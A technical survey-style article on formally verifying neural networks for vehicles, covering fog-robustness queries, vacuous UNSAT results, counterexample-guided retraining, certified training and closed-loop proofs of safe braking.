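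At ε = 1, the limits of 0.3 and 0.1 contradict each other. Just below full fog the images differ slightly, so a network could in theory satisfy both limits, but its output would have to change sharply in response to a tiny change in contrast. The engineer has to either end the companion property's range well before full fog or accept some braking on an empty road, which is reasonable because slowing down is often right when a driver can see nothing. Where both properties apply, their limits determine how much contrast the network must be able to use.

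### UNSAT for the wrong reason

A mistake in the query can also produce an UNSAT. If someone swaps the limits on the fog strength e and writes e ≥ 1 and e ≤ 0, no value of e meets both conditions. The solver then correctly reports that there is no counterexample, so any network would pass.

Specialists in formal verification call this vacuity. A requirement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A never happens, whatever B is. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the systematic detection of vacuity to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and says these checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, programs that verify hardware and software designs. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, describes the usual test, which is to replace one part of the requirement with "true" and then with "false". If the requirement holds both times, that part has no effect on the result.

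For a braking query, half of this test is enough to detect an empty region. Deleting the line y < 0.3 leaves only the fog and network constraints, and the solver should then return SAT. If it still returns UNSAT, the region is empty or the constraints contradict each other.

Some requirements contain a part that has no effect, no matter what system they describe. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example about a vehicle's speed, in which a condition on exceeding 100 adds nothing because a weaker condition on exceeding 80 already covers it. Engineers can find such mistakes before they have a network to verify.

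A wrong sign may remove only part of the region, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose the engineer writes p = 0.1 − 0.8ε for the obstacle pixel and adds the reasonable condition that pixels lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives negative values for every ε above 0.125, so the solver discards those fog strengths. At the remaining strengths, the obstacle gets darker as the fog thickens, and the brake output never drops below 0.6. The query therefore returns UNSAT. Deleting the last line gives SAT, as it should, so that check does not reveal the error. The engineer could find it by asking the solver for an image at ε = 0.9, since none exists.

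If the inequality in the last line is reversed to y > 0.3 instead of y < 0.3, the toy network gives SAT at ε = 0 with y = 0.6, and anyone who reads the "counterexample" will see that the car brakes well. The risk is with a network that never brakes, because its output is always 0 and the reversed query returns UNSAT, which appears to prove the network safe. Running the query on two dummy networks exposes the mistake, since a network that always outputs 0 should give SAT and one that always outputs 1 should give UNSAT.

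The formula should join the region to the violation with "and", as in Corsi and colleagues' definition, but *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) has "implies". Any input outside the region satisfies that version, so a solver could return SAT with an out-of-range fog strength such as 5. The "implies" is probably a slip in the text, because the NeVer2 software stores the input limits and the unsafe outputs separately.

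### A parking agent checked with Marabou

Researchers have verified limits on driving outputs, though in clear conditions. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, 2025) checks a network that parks an Audi e-tron in the driving simulator CARLA. The network's inputs are 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals, taken at five moments over one second. It outputs throttle, brake, steering and a reverse-gear command, and it parks successfully in 96 per cent of attempts.

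The researchers took three situations with a risk of collision and described two dangerous outputs for each. In one situation, another vehicle is behind the car, and one dangerous output is reverse gear with a throttle of at least 0.75 and a brake value of at most 0.01. All six queries returned UNSAT.

These results are weaker than they sound because each query covered only a single recorded input from a successful parking manoeuvre. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. For a fixed input, running the network once and reading its four outputs would have answered the query. The forbidden outputs also span a narrow range. A throttle of 0.74 in reverse is not among the forbidden outputs described above, and the other query for that situation covers only values from 0.05 to 0.5.

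The researchers then added random noise to the lidar signal, with 1,000 runs at each noise level. For one of the six constraints, the agent gave the forbidden output in 11 per cent of cases at one noise level. At higher levels it often stayed still, so most violation rates fell again. The researchers consider this useful because a stationary car can ask the driver to take over. That is reasonable in a car park, but a stationary car satisfies all six constraints by definition, since violating any of them requires some throttle. The constraints also need a property like the braking one, for instance that the agent moves when the way is free.

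An alternative is to detect the noise before the network acts on it. *Runtime Input Monitoring of a Reinforcement Learning-Based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Ballout, Berta and colleagues, 2025) compared three programs for this. The best choice depended on whether noisy examples were available during setup.

### A cruise controller with paired properties

A study of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, does use ranges of inputs. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate the controller of a production car, using a million randomly chosen situations for each setting. The networks have 30, 70 or 90 ReLUs. Their three inputs are the car's own speed, the relative speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the output is an acceleration a between −3 and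 1 m/s².

The researchers used their tool NeVer2 to check three properties. Near0 prohibits speeding up when the vehicle ahead is too close, and Far0 prohibits braking when it is far away. A tolerance excludes situations close to the dividing line between near and far. The table shows results for a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a safety margin of 5 metres.

| Property | Requirement | Proved with no tolerance | Proved with a tolerance of 20 m |
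|---|---|---|---|
| OutBounds | −3 ≤ a ≤ 1 for every input | All three networks | All three networks |
| Near0 | a ≤ 0 when too close | None | Only the network with 70 ReLUs |
| Far0 | a ≥ 0 when far away | None | Only the network with 30 ReLUs |

The failures without a tolerance are unsurprising because both properties apply on the dividing line. A network would have to output exactly 0 at every point on that line, and a network trained on examples almost never does. The results with a tolerance are more informative, since no network satisfied both properties even with 20 metres excluded on each side of the line.

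All runs took less than a minute. NeVer2's faster settings use approximate bounds and report "False" when these are too loose to prove the property, although "Unknown" would be more accurate. For Near0 on the network with 70 ReLUs, all three faster settings reported "False" with the 20-metre tolerance, but the complete setting proved the property in 11 seconds.

The region is also inconsistent with the definition of safe distance. Demarchi and colleagues define that distance by the car's own speed, but their formulas for Near0 and Far0 use the relative speed. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the definition gives 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 metres, whereas the formula gives 5 metres because the relative speed is 0. At a distance of 20 metres, the car is much too close by the definition, yet Far0 without a tolerance prohibits it from braking.

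The sign of the relative speed is also unclear. The paper describes it as the speed of the vehicle ahead relative to the car, which is normally negative when the gap is closing. Under that convention, a car 10 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s would count as far away, and Far0 would prohibit braking there too. A faithful copy of a production controller is unlikely to behave this way, yet one network provably satisfies Far0, so positive values probably mean that the gap is closing. Readers have to infer this from the controller's behaviour because the solver's answer is equally valid under either convention.

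The 2024 study by Demarchi and colleagues tested five properties on three cruise-control networks, and NeVer2's complete setting found a violation in all 15 combinations. Two other verifiers, NNV and α,β-CROWN, could not run these queries because the condition on distance depends on speed, so the input region is not a box with separate limits for each input. NNV's algorithm should have been able to handle the property, but the tool could not read it, which was the only reason it failed. Haze of variable colour creates the same difficulty because its query links the unknown u to the fog strength.

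## Training on the solver's counterexamples, 2010 to 2026

A SAT answer includes an image for which the network brakes too little, and an engineer can train the network on that image. The idea is older than the ReLU encodings. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced a network with an abstraction, a simpler description made of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". If the abstraction is safe, so is the network. A counterexample may be a false alarm, as with the straight lines that enclose the fog formula, and the remedy is to refine the abstraction and check again.

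In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella also added counterexamples to the training data to repair the network, as Boetius, Leue and Sutter note in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. The 2018 survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* calls Pulina and Tacchella's paper the seminal contribution to the field.

### Verify, penalise, retrain

Counterexample-guided training is a loop with four steps:

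1. Run the verifier on every scene. If all the answers are UNSAT, stop.
2. Add each counterexample to a list.
3. Retrain the network with a penalty of max(0, τ − y) for every image on the list.
4. Return to step 1.

The penalty is the amount by which the brake output y falls short of the threshold τ. With τ = 0.3, an output of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.1, and an output of 0.3 or more has none. Training minimises these penalties together with the ordinary loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on the original training images. Without the ordinary loss, the network could avoid every penalty by always braking.

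Nobody has to label the counterexamples, because the requirement gives the lowest acceptable output. If the solver times out, it produces neither a proof nor an image to train on, so the engineer has to allow more time or split the fog range.

### Two rounds on the toy network

The toy network computes y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ responds to contrast and h₂ to brightness. It starts with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and its output is below 0.3 at fog strengths between 0.375 and 0.875. Suppose retraining may change only these two weights and stops as soon as the penalty is 0.

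In the first round the solver returns ε = 0.5, where h₁ = 0.1, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.2. Changing w₂ does not change y for this image, so training raises w₁ until 0.1w₁ = 0.3, which gives w₁ = 3.

The network now passes at 0.5 but fails from there up to 0.875, and its lowest output is still 0.2, at ε = 0.75. The solver returns that fog strength. There h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2, so only w₂ matters, and training raises it to 1.5. The third query returns UNSAT. Between 0.5 and 0.75 the output is

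3(0.3 − 0.4ε) + 1.5(0.8ε − 0.4) = 0.3,

and it is never lower at other fog strengths.

On an empty road, the output is still 0 in clear air, but in fog it is now 0.6ε instead of 0.4ε, so the companion limit of 0.1 holds only up to a fog strength of about 0.17 instead of 0.25. No other choice of the two weights avoids this, because the image at ε = 0.5 requires w₁ to be at least 3 and the image at ε = 0.75 requires w₂ to be at least 1.5, but the companion limit holds up to 0.25 only if w₂ is at most 1.

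If an engineer runs the loop on both properties but retrains only on the latest counterexample, w₂ alternates between 1.5 and 1 forever. If the list keeps every counterexample, the penalty never reaches 0, so the engineer can at least see that the two properties conflict.

Changing an offset inside one of the hidden neurons gives other repairs.

| Repair | Lowest output with obstacle | Empty road, clear air | Empty road, full fog |
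|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weights raised to 3 and 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Offset in h₂ lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Offset in h₁ lowered from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three repairs satisfy the minimum-braking property. Lowering the offset in h₂ makes the car brake slightly on every empty road in clear weather. Lowering the offset in h₁ seems ideal under the two properties, but it causes unwanted braking that neither covers. The original network does not brake for a damp patch 0.1 darker than the surrounding road, while the repaired one brakes at 0.1.

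Ordinary training changes all the parameters at once, each in proportion to its effect on the penalty. At ε = 0.5, a small change in the offset of h₁ has 20 times the effect of an equal change in w₁, so training would mostly change that offset.

### Whether the loop ends

Each retrained network can fail on a new image, so repeating the four steps may never end. Boetius and colleagues analyse a stricter version without penalties. Each round looks for parameters that meet the requirement at every counterexample on the list while minimising, for example, the training loss or the change to the original network. The full repair problem has one condition for each of the infinitely many images in the region, but each round uses only finitely many of these conditions.

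If the strict version stops, its result also solves the full problem, because parameters that are best under a few of the conditions and also meet the rest are still best when all the conditions apply.

Penalties don't offer this guarantee. Suppose the solver had first returned ε = 0.625, where h₁ = 0.05 and h₂ = 0.1. Training on the penalty would raise w₁ to 2.4 and w₂ to 1.8. The next counterexample, at ε = 0.5, would raise w₁ to 3 and end the loop. The repaired network would brake at 0.72 on an empty road in full fog, compared with 0.6 for the earlier repair. The strict version, which picks the weights closest to the originals, ends at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5 from either first counterexample.

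Boetius and colleagues proved when the strict version must end:

| Model and verifier | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, worst counterexample each time | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, worst counterexample each time | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs, worst counterexample each time | Left open |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Verifier that stops at the first counterexample | No, even for linear models |

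For a linear model on a region with flat sides, the lowest output is always at a corner. The number of corners is finite, and each can enter the list only once. A similar argument works for the toy network if only its two weights change, because its lowest output is always at one of the fog strengths 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a normal network, retraining also moves the bends, so the worst image can be anywhere and can change after each retraining.

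The negative result for unbounded inputs relies on counterexamples that grow without limit. Fog strength lies between 0 and 1, so this cannot happen in a fog query.

A simple example proves the result for verifiers that stop early. A model has one parameter θ and output θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Each repair chooses the smallest θ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. A verifier that looks for the worst input returns x = 1, and the loop ends with θ = 1. A verifier that accepts any counterexample might return an increasing sequence that stays below 1/2, such as 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. Each repair sets θ to the latest of these values, so θ never reaches 1/2 and the loop never ends.

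*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* compares two versions of the verifier ERAN, one modified to find the worst counterexample and one that stops at the first. According to the paper's slides, stopping at the first was faster by more than 30 seconds in 86 per cent of the repairs of a digit classifier and 97 per cent of those of ACAS Xu networks. Finding the worst took fewer rounds in 56 and 79 per cent of the repairs, respectively, but each round took longer, which usually cancelled the benefit.

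On the digit classifier, the researchers saved more time by using gradient search as a falsifier and running the verifier only once the search found no more counterexamples. The search was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find counterexamples with larger violations. The final proof was still necessary because the verifier often found failures that the search had missed. For haze, a search like the one in *AdvHaze* could serve as the falsifier.

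Linear models don't need the loop. An engineer can list the corners, require the property at each and solve the problem once. In a test on models for database lookups, this method succeeded on 72 per cent of the models under the tighter error limit, while two loop-based methods succeeded on 58 and 30 per cent. These rates include models that needed no repair.

### Road images and counterexamples from sampling

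None of the studies in this section combines a solver, fog, a braking requirement and retraining. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed results on road images, but its counterexamples came from sampling and it used no fog. Its program pastes one to three cars onto one of 35 road backgrounds and varies the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the program places the cars, the correct answer for every picture is known.

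The network under test, squeezeDet, draws a box around each car it detects. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds. A picture counts as a counterexample if either is below 75 per cent. After training on 1,500 pictures, the network reached 98.5 per cent precision and 98.4 per cent recall on ordinary test pictures. Random sampling still found a counterexample every 30 seconds on average.

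Dreossi and colleagues added 750 counterexamples to the training data and tested the retrained networks on other counterexamples. Depending on the sampling method, precision rose by 14 to 16 percentage points and recall by 6 to 15. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs the existing pictures, raised precision by only 4.9 points and recall by 4.5.

The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing pictures the network got wrong. The retrained networks also saw 750 new pictures from the generator, which standard augmentation did not provide. A third group, trained on 750 new pictures chosen at random, would have separated the two effects.

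The researchers then repeated the cycle, adding counterexamples equal to 8 to 50 per cent of the original training set. The table shows precision in per cent, averaged over five experiments. They split each set of counterexamples in half for training and testing, and the scores are for the test half.

| Network (share added in last round) | Ordinary pictures | First set of counterexamples | Second set | Third set |
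|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | – | – |
| After one round (17%) | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | – |
| After two rounds (50%) | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After three rounds (17%) | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |
| After three rounds (50%) | 99.1 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 79.0 |

Retraining did not reduce precision on ordinary pictures. But in the third round, precision on the first set of counterexamples dropped from 86.5 per cent to 83.8 or 75.1 per cent, depending on how many new ones the researchers added. This looks like forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old cases while it learns new ones, though the training half of each earlier set had stayed in the data. An engineer therefore has to verify all the scenes again after every round, including those that passed before.

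Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the increasing search time as an informal measure of confidence in the network. This measure is weak because a longer search may only mean that the remaining failures lie in regions the sampler rarely covers.

They also recorded the settings of every counterexample in an "error table" and looked for patterns. In one set of 500 counterexamples, a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. Sampling only from the settings in these patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of these pictures gave about the same precision and recall as retraining on 750 from the other methods. *VERIFAI* (2019),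 a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks, includes both the retraining scheme and the error tables. Error tables would also suit solver-based work, where the columns could be fog strength, distance and type of obstacle.

### Training on proven bounds

In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give as a disadvantage of counterexample-guided training that the final network "may not be verification-friendly", meaning it can satisfy a property and still be hard to verify. They add that the method typically needs specially designed starting weights.

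The repaired toy network shows how it can arise. Its output is exactly 0.3 over a quarter of the fog range, because the penalty disappears as soon as the output reaches the threshold. No finite number of interval pieces can prove this minimum of 0.3, just as none could prove the original minimum of 0.2. With sixteen pieces, the proven minimum is 0.225. Raising the weights widened the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum from 0.05 to 0.075.

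Adding a margin to the penalty helps. If the penalty uses τ = 0.35 while the query keeps τ = 0.3, the weights rise to 3.5 and 1.75, and 28 interval pieces are enough for a proof.

Certified training goes further by including in the loss a proven lower bound on brake(x) − τ over a whole set of images. The verifier computes this bound, and training raises it until it is positive. This works because methods like CROWN compute the bound with multiplications and additions, so a computer can calculate how each weight affects it.

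The result depends on how tight the bounds are. With interval bounds over the whole fog range, the toy network's lower bound is 0 for all positive weights, so training cannot raise it. With the range split into sixteen pieces, certified training has to raise the weights to at least 4 and 2 before every piece has a bound of 0.3. The true minimum is then 0.4, so the network brakes harder than it has to. With the obstacle in clear air, its output is 1.2, more than full braking. Linear bounds avoid this because they prove the property for the weights 3 and 1.5 in one pass.

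In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) describe the same problem in large networks, where errors in the bounds can restrict training so much that performance suffers. One remedy is to compute the bounds for smaller sets of inputs. This has produced some of the best robustness results, but proving the property afterwards requires a search that can take exponential time. Koller and colleagues instead enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides, and train the network to keep it small. They report competitive performance with fast verification.

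A network that brakes harder as the fog thickens has a wide range of outputs but can still satisfy the minimum-braking property. For this property, it makes more sense to train on the lower bound alone than to train for a small set of outputs.

Li and colleagues combine certified training with counterexamples. They divide the input region into parts, penalise each part whose lower bound is negative and split the parts where training makes no progress. They also add a penalty for counterexamples. For a controller of a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, verification was 5 times faster after certified training than after training on counterexamples. This is one comparison on a system without a camera, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be for images.

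### Requirements written into the loss

Another approach adds the requirement to the loss from the start of training, using differentiable logic to translate a logical formula into a number that training can improve. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which "and" becomes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. For the single requirement y ≥ τ, the loop's penalty max(0, τ − y) would serve the same purpose.

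Bukhari and colleagues trained a network for a small robot car on a Lego road. The network estimates the position of the track's centre from a 112 × 112 pixel camera image. They required local robustness, meaning that small pixel changes should move the estimate only slightly. During training, they used gradient search to look for the worst change near each image, and the logical loss penalised any violation. They trained one network with this loss and one without it, using only 385 images.

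The network trained with the logical loss met the requirement much more often in tests, but the researchers could not prove that either network met it. They ran four verifiers through a common interface. One returned "unknown" and three stopped with errors, at least two because they didn't support the network's layers. α,β-CROWN would have needed changes because the network estimates positions instead of choosing a label.

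A fifth tool, NNV, computed output bounds for one sample image. The table shows the horizontal position of the track centre in pixels.

| Largest pixel change (normalised) | Ordinary training | Training with logical loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

At 0.01 the bounds cover the full width of the image, so they give no information. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may just be loose. They name max-pooling and the smooth tanh output function as obstacles to verification, so it helps to choose layers the verifier can handle before training starts. The researchers did not retrain the network after verification, so the study does not test the full loop of verification and retraining.

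### Changing the weights directly

Retraining is an indirect way to correct a few outputs. Boetius and colleagues list methods that calculate new weights instead. Goldberger, Katz and colleagues (2020) used a verifier for this, aiming to change the original weights as little as possible. In the toy network, this means finding the smallest weight change that satisfies w₁ ≥ 3 and w₂ ≥ 1.5. The calculation is easy because the output is linear in those two weights. If an offset may change too, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and the problem is much harder.

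Another method, which uses decoupled networks, guarantees that the repair finishes and is optimal, but only for input spaces with at most two dimensions. Most image problems have more, but haze over one photograph has only one unknown, its strength, or two if its grey level can also vary. In principle, the method could therefore repair a network for one scene at every fog strength. However, a repair calculated for one scene may make the network worse on others. Boetius and colleagues report no measurements for either method.

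### Random seeds and unseen scenes

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in the seed on handwritten digits. They gave α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove local robustness for 100 test images. At a pixel change of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3 per cent of the images on average. The standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 percentage points for this success rate, but only 0.057 points for accuracy.

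For a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. The best improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that those improvements are unconvincing.

They have shown that a comparison needs several seeds, but their argument against the 11 papers is weaker. They trained their own networks in the ordinary way, whereas those papers mostly study methods designed to increase certified robustness, and such methods may also reduce the variation between seeds. The count also doesn't distinguish proofs missed because the network fails from those missed because the verifier ran out of time. A study claiming that counterexample training helps against fog would still have to repeat both the training and the comparison with several seeds.

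A proof about a network holds regardless of its random seed, but the seed matters for scenes outside the proof. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks with the most proofs on one half also had the most on the other. They did for the digits, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the size of the pixel change. The lower figure is very uncertain because there were only ten networks.

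The training loop makes this problem worse because it adjusts the network to the same scenes on which it is then verified. An engineer can keep some scenes out of the loop and verify the network on them only at the end. If 180 of 200 such scenes return UNSAT, the network probably has the property in about 90 per cent of similar scenes, give or take four percentage points. If the engineer then used the 20 failures for more training, the estimate would no longer be valid, and the next check would need new scenes.

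## From one image to a car that stops, 2018 to 2026

A car can still hit the obstacle even if its network meets the minimum-braking property on every scene, including those kept out of training, because the property covers each image separately and stopping in time depends on the network's outputs over many images. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds to stop, and a camera running at 20 images a second records 100 images in that time.

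### Passing every image and still colliding

For a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle, with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the threshold τ was 0.5, assuming the brakes act at once. If the network outputs exactly 0.5 on every image, a car that arrives at 22 m/s instead of 20 passes the check on each image but hits the obstacle at 9.2 m/s (33 km/h).

Small errors also add up. If the output is 0.45 throughout, the car is too fast at the halfway point and would need 0.55 to stop in time. With 5 metres left it would need 0.95, and with less than 4.5 metres left even full braking would not stop it in time.

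On the other hand, a car can recover from a few bad frames. In the table, the network outputs 0 on the first images and the car keeps its speed of 20 m/s.

| Images with no braking | Distance left | Output needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 m | 0.51 |
| 10 | 40 m | 0.63 |
| 20 | 30 m | 0.83 |
| 25 | 25 m | 1 |

A failure on a single image violates the property as badly as possible, yet it adds only one metre to the stopping distance. A solver can correctly return that image as a counterexample, but the image alone does not show that the car would crash.

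A direct proof about the whole stop would need 100 copies of the network, joined by equations for the car's motion. Most tools work one step at a time. They compute a box of distances and speeds that the car can reach within 0.05 seconds and start the next step from that box. Like intervals inside a network, the boxes can combine values that never occur together, such as a near, fast car and the gentle braking meant for a distant, slow one. This makes the next box too large, which further widens the range of network outputs over it. After enough steps, the box may include a collision that no real car would have.

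### A floor plan cut into pieces

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) combines the sensor, the network and the robot's motion in one query. The robot moves among straight-edged obstacles and carries a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in each of a fixed set of directions.

If a laser beam points straight at a wall at position 10, a robot at position x reads 10 − x. This formula changes only when the beam moves from one edge to another. Sun and colleagues therefore draw lines from every obstacle corner, backwards along each beam direction. These lines divide the floor plan into pieces within which each beam always hits the same edge, so the whole scan is a linear function of the robot's position, plus a constant.

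For two pieces A and B, the solver looks for values that meet five conditions:

- The robot is in A.
- The scan follows the linear formula for A.
- The command is what the network computes from the scan.
- The next position follows from the command and the equation of motion, which is also linear.
- The next position is in B.

UNSAT means the robot cannot get from A to B in one step. Repeating the query gives a map of all possible steps. If the robot's state includes its speed, each piece also covers only a small range of speeds. The program marks every piece that touches an obstacle, then keeps marking pieces with a step into a marked one until there are none left to mark. A robot that starts in an unmarked piece never collides, however long it runs.

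The map can be too pessimistic because it can join steps that the robot cannot take in sequence. For example, the robot may be able to move to B from one corner of A, but to C only from a part of B that it never enters from A. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of beams and corners, so Sun and colleagues first test steps into groups of pieces and examine single pieces only where necessary.

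The method doesn't extend to cameras, because as a car approaches an obstacle, the edges in the image move from pixel to pixel, and each pixel's brightness depends on texture and light as well as position. Sun and colleagues also assume that the scanner always faces the same way, and their formula doesn't account for fog.

### Commands that are safe for a trip of any length

In another approach, an engineer first proves which commands are safe in each state of the car, without including the network in the proof. A verifier then checks that the network issues only those commands.

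The first proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computer instructions with continuous motion. The proof is about a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands for every state. If a car can always brake at 8 m/s² and receives a new command every 0.05 seconds, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s and travels one more metre if it coasts until the next command. At that speed, the envelope therefore permits coasting at any distance above 26 metres. At 25.2 metres, it requires a brake output of about 0.8.

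To prove the envelope safe, the engineer needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every permitted command. Here the invariant is that the car could stop within the remaining distance by braking fully. Since every permitted command preserves this condition, the car never collides, however long the trip, and the engineer doesn't have to compute 100 boxes in a row.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced VerSAILLE, a method that turns such proofs into queries about networks. Each query checks whether a state can meet the invariant while the network's command lies outside the envelope. An UNSAT result proves that the car with this network is safe for unlimited time.

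Although this query is open-loop, it settles the closed-loop question because its threshold changes with speed and distance and its region contains every state from which the car can still stop. The minimum-braking property has a fixed τ and covers only a few scenes. It is also stricter than necessary in places. At 50 metres, for example, it requires braking where the envelope would let the car coast.

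Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, which verifiers for linear constraints cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, encloses such curves between straight lines, as in the fog encoding, and passes the linear part of the query to an existing verifier. To rule out false alarms, Mosaic takes the region around each counterexample where no ReLU changes state, which makes the network a single linear function. An SMT solver can then check the exact curve in that region with only as many unknowns as the network has inputs.

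Teuber and colleagues tested this on eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each previous advisory. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the analysis covered other aircraft in level flight. They proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six took 3.7 to 5.5 hours each and had 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, a network that had told the pilot to climb reversed its advice, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. One of the two proofs needed more than the straight-line approximation.

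All of these networks receive distances and speeds as numbers instead of camera images, so the proofs do not involve fog.

### A highway agent that had hardly ever seen an emergency stop

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to a car following another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is the program that checks the proofs about motion. Their envelope requires that the car could still stop behind the one in front if that driver braked as hard as possible. It allows for varying reaction times and for brakes that do not always reach full strength.

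The network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues had to train it themselves, because the agents supplied with the simulator, highway-env, did not match the written specification. In those agents, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s sped up towards the new target of 15 m/s.

The verifier took 3.6 hours to list all the counterexamples, which lay in 14,917 regions. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the car in front made an emergency stop each time. The agent crashed in 996 of the runs, although all of them started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. The same agent drove without fault in the simulator's ordinary traffic.

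Prebet and colleagues trace the difference to the simulator. It moves the other cars with a model designed for studying traffic jams, in which drivers rarely brake hard, so the agent got almost no practice with emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the agent full braking power, although the specification allows less, and it started from a narrow range of situations. The 996 crashes cannot show which of these three mattered most, because the test combined an emergency stop by the car in front with weaker brakes.

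They then trained a second, smaller network. This time, each car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step, and most runs began in states that met the invariant.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
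| Crashes simulated from them, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from them, braking car in front | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns are not fully comparable, because the second query allowed up to five cars instead of two and assumed a fixed braking strength. But the verifier found thousands of crashes even though the zero in the first row would have persuaded most testers that the system was safe. Prebet and colleagues did not train on the counterexamples themselves, so the result does not show whether the training loop would have done better.

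The simulator, which computes motion in coarse time steps, was again the cause of some crashes that seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 runs in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the second agent's car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could. With finer time steps, these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

An unsafe network can still drive if software checks each command against the envelope. Prebet and colleagues tried a monitor that replaces a forbidden command with braking, and a shield that picks the permitted command the network ranks highest. The first network had no crashes with either one in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. For a camera-based car in fog, the accuracy of the distance estimate used in the check would limit this protection.

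### A small network in place of the camera

A closed-loop proof that includes the camera needs a model that produces an image for every state of the car. Earlier work used generators similar to those used for single images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaced these with a generator whose inputs all have a physical meaning.

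The test case is emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 m/s, and must stop before reaching it. Twenty times a second, a camera takes a 32 × 32 pixel picture and a perception network uses it to estimate the distance to the obstacle. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, receives this estimate and the car's true speed and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1.

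The image model generates a picture from the distance and the sun's height, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The distance determines the shapes, and the sun's height changes the appearance by rescaling and shifting whole channels, the layers of numbers from which the model builds the image. Apart from the multiplication used for rescaling, the model uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound. It has about 29,000 parameters, and training on images from the CARLA simulator took 30 seconds.

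Akinwande and colleagues compared the model's images with simulator images that were not in its training data. They used root mean square error (RMSE), which measures how far off pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The other models in the table are GANs, generators trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones.

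| Images | Model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

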